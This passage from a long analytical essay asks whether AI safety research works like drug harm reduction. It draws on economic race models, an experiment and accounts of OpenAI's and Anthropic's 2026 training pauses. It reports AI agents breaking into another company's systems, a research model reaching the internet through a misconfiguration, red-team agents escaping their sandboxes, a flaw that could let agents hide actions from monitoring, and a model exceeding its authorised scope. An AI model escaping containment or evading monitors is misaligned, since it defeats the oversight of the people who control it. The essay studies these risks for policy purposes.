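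The effect of better safety methods depends on how close companies already are to what the group calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety will already be there, so they cannot turn a safety gain into more performance, and the gain always reduces risk. Companies that care about safety operate well short of the boundary and can respond to a safety gain by increasing performance. This may cancel out a small gain entirely, and only a gain large enough to carry them to the boundary is guaranteed to make the world safer. This result is close to Trammell's U-shape, and it oddly implies that safety research is most reliably useful when companies are reckless.

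In the group's model, risk can end up higher than before, rather than just losing the whole safety gain, only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula decides who wins the competition. The group considers both assumptions quite restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. Trammell reaches a more pessimistic result without any rival in his model, but his formula includes something like the first assumption, because S makes every level of capability safer in the same way. A safety method that works well on today's systems but poorly on far more capable ones would not have that property, so it would be less likely to backfire, though also less useful where the danger is greatest.

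The web app keeps the boundary fixed, but a real safety method might help researchers push it outwards. Modeling Cooperation accepts that even companies at the boundary would then compensate somewhat, though probably less than companies far from it.

Competition can also enter Trammell's model through k. If a rival is going to deploy its own system, a developer that abstains does not get ordinary life without AI, so abstaining is worth less to it and k is lower. As a rough illustration, suppose k falls from 1 to 0. At S = 1, the developer goes from abstaining, with certain survival, to deploying one unit of capability, with a 37% chance of survival. More safety work then leaves survival at 37%. In this version, rivalry itself greatly lowers survival, which leaves less room for safety work to lower it further.

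### The Chicago race model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety slows it down but lowers the chance of what the economists call doom.

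In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and with a higher risk of doom. Firms expect to gain from AGI until their number passes a critical level, after which they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita work, explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

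In a made-up example, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 100. With three equal firms, each expects to gain about 7 (0.8 × 100/3 − 20), but with five, each expects to lose 4. A firm that dropped out would still face the 20% chance of disaster and expect to lose 20, so all five race, although each would be better off if none did. In the full model, the risk would also rise as firms joined, making each firm worse off.

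*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which firms invest at an expected loss, and suggests that well-designed legal liability could deter firms from deploying unsafe systems.

The result most relevant to harm reduction is that giving every firm more resources can reduce the risk of doom when few firms are racing but increases it once their number passes a critical point. The reduction is possible because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. In both cases, extra resources bring AGI sooner. The model doesn't cover new safety methods, but a method that achieves the same safety at lower cost frees up money and computing power much as a bigger budget would. If that comparison is right, the same method might help when three firms are racing and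 do harm when ten are. The comparison is only approximate, though, because a cheaper method also makes each dollar spent on safety go further, which a bigger budget does not.

The economists consider several remedies, including fewer competitors, limits on resources, and a cautious public AGI project that would encourage private firms to be careful. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. This supports the hope, common among people who join a relatively careful AI company, that its example will spread, but only if the company actually slows down and its rivals believe that it will.

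### When safety progress makes restraint easier

Better safety does not have to encourage racing. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Below the threshold there is no risk of disaster. Above it, the risk depends on how far ahead of the threshold the leading firm is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means keeping level with the threshold.

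Faster safety progress favours pacing. A firm that keeps level with safety can grow as fast as safety does, so when safety moves quickly it gives up little by not racing. Let d be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race together, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Pacing together pays at least as well as racing together when the risk of disaster per year from racing is at least

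(1 − g) × d

Suppose that d is 5% a year and racing carries a constant 2% yearly risk of disaster. If safety advances at a fifth of full speed, the threshold is 4%, and the firms do better by racing. If it advances at four-fifths of full speed, the threshold is 1%, and they do better by pacing. Even then they might not pace, because each might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that a race remains possible even when safety advances at close to full speed. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, since one can build a lead before its rival reacts.

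In this model too, capability rises with safety. When the firms pace themselves, faster safety progress speeds up AI development, which by itself looks like full compensation, but the risk stays at zero throughout. Fudenberg and Koh differ from Trammell on what safety work does. They treat it as raising the level of capability that companies can reach without danger, while Trammell treats that level as fixed and safety work as only making it less dangerous to exceed. Real safety research could do either. A proof that a certain kind of system cannot escape its developers' control would raise the safe level, whereas a monitor that catches most but not all dangerous behaviour would make exceeding that level less risky and more tempting.

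*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of doing more safety research and going slower. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies each put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety. The table shows the results under two rules.

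| Rule for all three companies | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| 25% of computing power goes to safety | 53.6% |
| One common limit on capability research | 4.1% |

Because Gan assumes diminishing returns, five times as much computing power for safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A limit shared by all companies works better because it lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69, which gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the reduction in risk is much smaller.

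These percentages are illustrative, not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%. The results depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly safety knowledge accumulates, and in some versions slowing down even increases risk, because it means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. Still, the model shows a weakness in the harm-reduction argument for AI safety work, which usually takes the pace of development as given. If the pace matters much more than the amount of safety research, even a small speed-up in response to better safety methods could undo the benefit of a lot of research.

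### What anyone has measured

No published study seems to have measured whether AI developers take more risk after they obtain better safety methods. Harm reduction has been found to rarely increase risky behaviour among drug users, but there is no equivalent finding for AI companies yet.

The closest evidence comes from an online experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired participants as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of game money, worth £2, but a winner who had played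 unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds played unsafely multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Lowering the maximum from 60% to 10% works like a safety measure that removes five-sixths of the harm per use. Players then chose the unsafe option about 15% more often, which offset only about 3% of the gain, because cancelling it would have taken six times as many unsafe choices. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% had no visible effect on their choices.

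I would not put much weight on the 3%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, after the other results had surprised them, so players were not randomly assigned between it and the other versions. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Its difference from the 60% version is barely significant when the researchers compare players' averages, and not significant in their regressions, which adjust for nationality and other characteristics. One caption in the paper reverses the difference, but in both the summary figures and the regressions, unsafe play was most common at the lowest risk.

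Players also seem not to have calculated much. Over nine rounds, the game's expected length, two players who always chose the unsafe option would each expect about 61 units when the maximum risk was 10%, but only about 7 when it was 90%. Two who always chose the safe option would get 59 in either case. People still played unsafely more than half the time at 90%. An AI company with lawyers, investors and a safety team might respond much more strongly to a change in risk than strangers playing for a few pounds, or it might be just as caught up in the race.

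The opponent's previous move did predict unsafe play. In the simpler of the regressions that include earlier moves, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made one. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less secure. The effect is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and the researchers had not planned either of these tests in advance. They also warn that the associations do not prove that one player's move caused the next. Unlike a catastrophe in the race models, which hurts everyone, the setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk.

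*The Perils of Agency* (2026) offers a little evidence of how developers behave in practice. It examines developers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and reports that their safety measures also made the products less agentic. The developers chose which risks to address largely by what the business stood to lose, and paid less attention to harm further from the product. If a new method kept agents safe without limiting them, the obvious next step for these developers would be to restore the autonomy they had given up, which could leave the product better but no safer than before.

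Measuring how developers respond to better safety methods would be hard. Companies release more capable systems every few months regardless, so a release that follows a safety improvement doesn't show that the improvement led to it. There are too few frontier developers to convincingly compare those that adopted a method with those that did not, and a method that works soon spreads to the rest. Internal records would help most, especially records of why a company delayed a system and what persuaded it to go ahead. Only the companies have these records, as was the case with tobacco companies and low-tar cigarettes.

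## Would AI development go on anyway? The pauses of 2026

The first of the five conditions, that the activity will go on anyway, is easy to accept for drug use. Millions of people in the United States inject drugs, many are dependent, and no official can make them all stop. The most capable AI systems, however, come from a few companies, whose managers choose whether to start each large training run. In 2026 two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped or delayed such runs several times. Those choices are the best evidence so far on whether frontier AI development is as hard to stop as drug use.

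In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had committed himself to racing and had said flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the reasoning behind harm reduction, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may prevent very little harm and lose its influence over how they build AI.

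### What the companies stopped

Six months later, both companies were stopping work. The table lists the main interruptions to training.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, August | Larger runs for future versions of its Astra model | Until 28 August for the largest | Some small experimental runs stayed on hold |
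| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Planned to start in January |

Two events led to the August stops. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI uses this label for a model that can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow work on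 such a model until it had the right safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

Anthropic, whose models had caused similar but less severe incidents, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The next day, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level but that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI began a restricted release in early September. It at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems.

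Less than three weeks after that announcement, an OpenAI research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training again. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. The company announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed.

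Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

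In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's delay in November differs from the others because no incident led to it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. The delay applies to pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if the improvements are not good enough by January. The company had also recently suspended the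 public release of new frontier models, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

### Whether better safeguards led to more releases

OpenAI said it released Astra because its safeguards had improved. If it would otherwise have withheld the model, the release was a case of risk compensation.

This could still have been a good trade. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by 79%, from 41% to 8.5%. By the break-even formula, the damage from such requests would return to its old level if people made 4.8 times as many of them, or if each one that got through did 4.8 times as much harm. Nobody has measured either, but OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more capable than its predecessor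 at finding and exploiting security flaws. The percentages come from OpenAI's own tests and cover only one of several layers of protection, so they can't show whether the release did net harm.

Whether the safeguards caused the release at all depends on what OpenAI would have done without them.

| What OpenAI would have done without the new safeguards | What the safeguards changed |
|---|---|
| Released Astra at about the same time | The release became safer, with no risk compensation |
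| Released it months later | The release came sooner and was safer |
| Never released it | The release happened only because of the safeguards |

There is some evidence for each row. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in early August it would eventually release Astra, which counts against the last row. OpenAI's framework ruled out an immediate release, which counts against the first. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February, so the framework doesn't prove what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had taken a year.

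GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger hint. If OpenAI shelved the model because it overstepped its limits, the company would probably have released it in October had it had a better way to keep the model within them. Danger was apparently holding OpenAI back, and Trammell's model predicts risk compensation in that situation.

The restart of OpenAI's large training run raises the same problem. OpenAI resumed the run on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements, and about three weeks later the research model reached the internet. If the requirements made OpenAI too confident, they partly caused the incident. But without them, OpenAI might have restarted anyway, with a worse result. OpenAI has also not said whether the model came from that run. A few decisions at two companies are too little evidence to settle the question.

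### The case that companies can stop

One reading of the 2026 pauses is that people who say AI development "will happen anyway" are describing a choice as if it were a fact. No law forced OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, and they had no agreement with each other. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing on the Nasdaq, when it had new shareholders to please.

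Amodei's own argument has moved in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This doesn't strictly contradict his January essay, since he could hold that powerful AI is inevitable but its dangers are not. But he now also wants companies to choose the pace of development, which the harm-reduction argument takes as given.

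OpenAI has gone at least as far in its public statements. It says it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This commitment implies that OpenAI believes it is able to stop, and the company thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make the same one.

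The head of a leading AI company who predicts that AI development will continue is one of the few people who decide whether it does, whereas a harm reduction volunteer who expects people to go on injecting drugs has almost no power over whether they do. The company head's prediction also gives rivals a reason to keep going.

### The case that the stops changed little

The other reading starts from how short and limited the pauses were. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though it held some runs back for longer. Anthropic's six-week pause covers one stage of one model, and its smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A reader who replied to StanislavKrym wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done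 anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Both are guesses, because Anthropic has not published a schedule showing when it had planned to begin.

Six weeks is still a serious loss if the race is as close as Amodei says. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so against a rival three months behind, Anthropic would lose nearly half its lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, although a broker also recommended them that day. The article cites an editor at Semafor, a news site, who argues that slower progress suits AI companies because each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

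Other developers did not have to slow down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must follow a safety car and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In early November, the month of Anthropic's delay, it launched GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to a headline alongside Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

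The US government has not wanted a slowdown either. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

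The results of the pauses support this second reading, since they delayed a few models by weeks. But in almost every case one company acted alone, so the pauses provide little evidence of what the companies could do together or what a government could require of them.

### What developers say they would do together

The word "pacing" comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter that prominent safety experts had signed by August. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter called for preparing to slow AI development if necessary, and people argued about whether even preparing made sense.

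On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

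He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The others depend on rivals or governments, and Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let the companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the full plan and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work.

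The November essay gives a rough idea of how much rivals' behaviour matters to Anthropic. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which it may lengthen. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Competition is the obvious explanation for the difference, though Anthropic might also have started with a short wait because nobody has tried the rule.

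American companies also could not safely slow down by themselves for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. He says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their current pace, a joint American slowdown would use up that lead within a year. Limits on chip exports, which Amodei supports, might extend the lead, and Chinese progress might slow if it depends on copying American models. Otherwise, a two-year slowdown needs the third step.

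Companies also need evaluators to verify that other companies are keeping their word. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators have so far had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first would lose its force if China stopped too, but the other two are reasons to go on even if everyone else stopped. The blogger thezvi therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

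Whether Amodei would accept a pause that everyone joined would show how far the comparison with harm reduction fits Anthropic. Someone who hands out clean needles would usually be glad if nobody injected drugs. If Amodei would turn down such a pause, "it will happen anyway" is not his main reason for building AI, and the case for Anthropic depends on whether the benefits are worth the risk.

### One company and all of them

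A developer can be right that AI development would go on without it, even if development would not go on if every developer stopped. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability in 12, 14 and 20 months. The table shows when the first company would get there if some of them stopped and the others carried on as before.

| Who stops | First arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 14 months | 2 months |
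| Second company only | 12 months | None |
| Third company only | 12 months | None |
| Leader and second company | 20 months | 8 months |
| All three | None while they hold back | As long as they hold back |

Each company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little or nothing. The delays from each company stopping alone add up to two months, but the first two can gain eight months by stopping together, and all three can gain as much time as they like. Development looks inevitable to each company because the others have decided to continue.

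Roger Dearnaley, another reader who replied to StanislavKrym, describes how Anthropic's managers might see this. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points, so they keep going. But the rival's managers may believe the same about their own company. At least one company is wrong, and both keep going. The comparison also leaves out what would happen if everyone slowed down. If the chance of a good outcome were then 90%, all of them would do better by slowing down together, though each would still do worse by slowing down alone.

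Whether the first condition holds therefore depends on who is asking. It almost certainly holds for a single employee, whom a company can usually replace. The LessWrong author who defends AI security work as harm reduction is in roughly this position and can reasonably assume it. The condition holds less well for a company that leads the field, because its pause can gain some weeks or months and may persuade others to follow. It is doubtful for the leading American companies together, at least over a period of months, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused for weeks without the other's help. Nobody knows whether it holds for all developers worldwide.

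An employee has to take companies' decisions as given, but a government can change them. It is therefore a mistake to base advice to a government on the employee's premise that AI development would go on anyway. Amodei similarly says that only a law would make every company comply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI has not said what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

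The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute propose an agreement that would apply to nearly everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications. Because the two countries do not trust each other, much of the plan covers how each could verify the other's compliance. Neither government has come close to accepting it.

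Even the second of Amodei's steps may be illegal, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be forming a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. If it would not be lawful, competition law is one reason each company's rivals will go on anyway, and Congress could change that law.

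## Harm that falls on everyone and cannot be undone

Even if AI development could not be stopped, the harm-reduction argument would still require that the remaining harm fall mainly on those who choose the activity, and that people be able to see and correct mistakes. The measures examined so far differ widely in how well they meet these last two conditions.

| Measure | Who bears the remaining harm | Would a mistake show? | Could anyone undo it? |
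|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchange and naloxone | Mostly users, and people they infect | Yes, in counts of infections and deaths | Yes, a programme can close |
| Prescribed opioids | Patients, and anyone who buys resold tablets | Partly, since nobody knows how many tablets patients sold | Yes, British Columbia tightened its rules in 2025 |
| Low-tar cigarettes | Mostly smokers | Only after decades | The labels, but not the deaths |
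| Solar geoengineering | Everyone, including people not yet born | Ozone damage probably, weaker emission cuts hardly | Only slowly, because of termination shock |
| Safety methods for frontier AI | Everyone, if there is a catastrophe | Small failures would, but a final one would show too late | Not after a final one |

People often explain the last row by saying that an AI catastrophe could kill everybody. That possibility combines three differences that affect the argument in different ways: who bears the harm, how many times they face it, and whether anyone can learn from a failure.

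### People who never chose the risk

Harm reduction is based on rights as well as results. According to Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?*, people who use drugs keep all their human rights, including the rights to life and health, and abstinence is an individual choice that nobody should impose. The US National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Principles of Harm Reduction* calls drug users the "primary agents" of reducing their own harm and says they should have a "real voice" in the programmes that serve them.

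These rights give supporters an argument they can still make when the evidence about total harm is uncertain. If a needle exchange protected its clients from HIV but they injected so much more that total harm stayed the same, a supporter could still argue that someone who injects is entitled to a clean needle, as a climber is entitled to a rope, and that the extra injecting is the client's own decision.

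An AI company cannot argue this way, because a right to risk one's own life doesn't include a right to risk other people's. The right to life at stake is that of everyone the system endangers, which is a reason to make AI safer but also a reason to stop the company. The principle that affected people should have a voice also applies differently. A syringe programme can consult its clients, but AI affects the whole public, who would need a say in whether companies build such systems as well as in how safely they do it.

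*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly objects that laboratories making viruses more lethal endanger "bystanders who did not sign up to have their lives risked".

Drug use also harms people who did not choose it, through infection and possibly through resold tablets, and these harms to others have often been an argument for harm reduction. The International Harm Reduction Association (2013) counts families and the community among those who benefit from harm reduction, and needle exchanges may protect people who never visit them. Bystanders would similarly gain from an AI safety method that lowered the total risk, so they would have little reason to object that they had not been consulted.

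AI safety work can therefore still be justified without the autonomy argument, but only by its results. The third condition matters a great deal, because bystanders gain nothing if a developer uses the whole safety gain to build more capable systems.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe why a developer might make that trade when society would not. The developer may take an outsized share of the gains if the technology turns out well, or ignore some of the harm to others if it turns out badly. Suppose a further step in development is equally likely to add 100 to society's welfare or subtract 120, and the developer receives 10 of the gain but bears only 5 of the loss. On average, society loses 10 but the developer gains 2.5, so the developer goes ahead. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developer's staff, so they have more reason to be careful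 than this example assumes. But they would still be deciding for billions of others, many of whom might judge the gamble differently.

### The same gamble many times

Someone who survives one injection may inject again the next day, and the risk accumulates. The risk from AI would accumulate in the same way if each year of development brought another chance of catastrophe. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

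| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Years of exposure | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 33% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% |
| 10% | 15 | 21% |
| 18% | 10 | 14% |

Suppose that the risk is 20% a year and that safer methods halve it. The chance of getting through five years rises from 33% to 59%. If companies respond by doubling the exposure, for example by running twice as many dangerous projects, that is equivalent to ten years at 10%. The chance falls to 35%, which is still slightly better than it was without the safer methods. The break-even point is the number of years n at which 0.9ⁿ equals 0.8⁵:

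n = 5 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.9 ≈ 10.6

Exposure therefore has to rise to about 2.1 times its original level to cancel the gain, which is close to the factor of two that the ordinary formula gives when a measure halves the harm per use.

The small difference arises because hazards, unlike yearly probabilities, add up over time. A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs at a given moment, provided it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) converts a cumulative hazard H into a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A yearly risk of 20% corresponds to a hazard of 0.223, and 10% to 0.105. The safer methods therefore cut the hazard by 53%, and putting r = 0.53 into 1/(1 − r) gives 2.1.

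Irreversibility alone does not defeat the harm-reduction argument, because it does not change the break-even point. But it makes being wrong about the third condition worse. If a drug programme halves the harm per use but triples use, total harm rises by 50%. If officials notice and close the programme after two years, the extra harm equals one normal year's harm. If companies triple their exposure in the AI example, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 33% to 21%, and once a catastrophe happens, nobody can limit the harm by closing the programme.

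Overestimating a safety method is just as harmful. If new methods cut the yearly risk only from 20% to 18%, but companies believe the risk has halved and double their exposure, the chance of avoiding the harm falls to 14%. Smokers made a similar mistake with low-tar cigarettes.

Permanence also changes what counts as success. A syringe programme that kept infections at half their old rate for fifty years would be a great success. But a catastrophe risk held at 10% a year for fifty years would leave only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the risk has to keep falling. If it started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would stay above about 81%, however long development continued.

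Exposure is also harder to define for AI than for drugs. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a more capable one. State hazard builds up every month, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A company that reaches the same capability sooner adds nothing to the step hazard and spends fewer months accumulating state hazard at each level, but safety research has less time to find protections.

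Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the state hazard is 0.01 a month and that reaching some capability adds a step hazard of 0.20.

| Pace of development | Cumulative hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.38 | 32% |
| 36 months, with nothing learned | 0.56 | 43% |
| 36 months, with research that halves both hazards | 0.28 | 24% |

Going slower makes things worse if nobody uses the extra time to learn anything useful.

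### What people can learn by waiting

Drug programmes produce evidence as they run. *Harm reduction in the USA* lists two basic components of research in the field, one of which is measuring the harm that better programmes could reduce. The United States has tens of thousands of overdose deaths a year to study, yet researchers still disagree about whether needle exchanges raised the number.

Nobody could use data from a terminal event, and years without one provide very little evidence about the risk. In the example above, five years without a disaster would happen 59% of the time if the yearly risk were 10%, and 33% of the time if it were 20%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then be only 64% confident in the lower one. A company could go that long without a disaster and still not know whether its safety methods had worked.

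Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental policy, where a valley cannot be restored once a dam has flooded it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, quasi-option value arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible decision and an opportunity to learn.

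Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a two-period example. Suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of doing damage worth 150. The government learns which outcome will occur before the second period begins, and if it has waited, it can still build then.

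| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 60 |
| Wait, ignoring what it will learn | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 |
| Wait, and build only if the news is good | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |

If the government overlooks the fact that it will learn something, it builds now, because building is worth 60 and waiting is worth 50. If it takes the learning into account, waiting is worth 80, so it waits. The quasi-option value is the 30 that learning adds to the value of waiting. In this example it equals the expected loss the government avoids by not building when the news is bad, which is 20% of 150. Building now would be right only if the first-period benefit were more than 30.

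Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that the result still allows irreversible actions when the immediate benefit is large enough to outweigh the value of waiting. With AI, that benefit might include life-saving medicines that arrive sooner. But the possible loss is also far larger than a flooded valley. If the 20% chance of losing 150 became a 1% chance of losing 100,000, building now would be justified only if the immediate benefit were more than 1,000.

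Waiting preserves an option only if nobody else can take it away. The government in the example controls the valley, so waiting is worth much more to it than to a single AI developer whose rivals continue development.

The other requirement is that people learn something in the meantime. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Gan illustrates how much depends on this with a scenario in which a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without any protection, the most capable system would pose 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were only half as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

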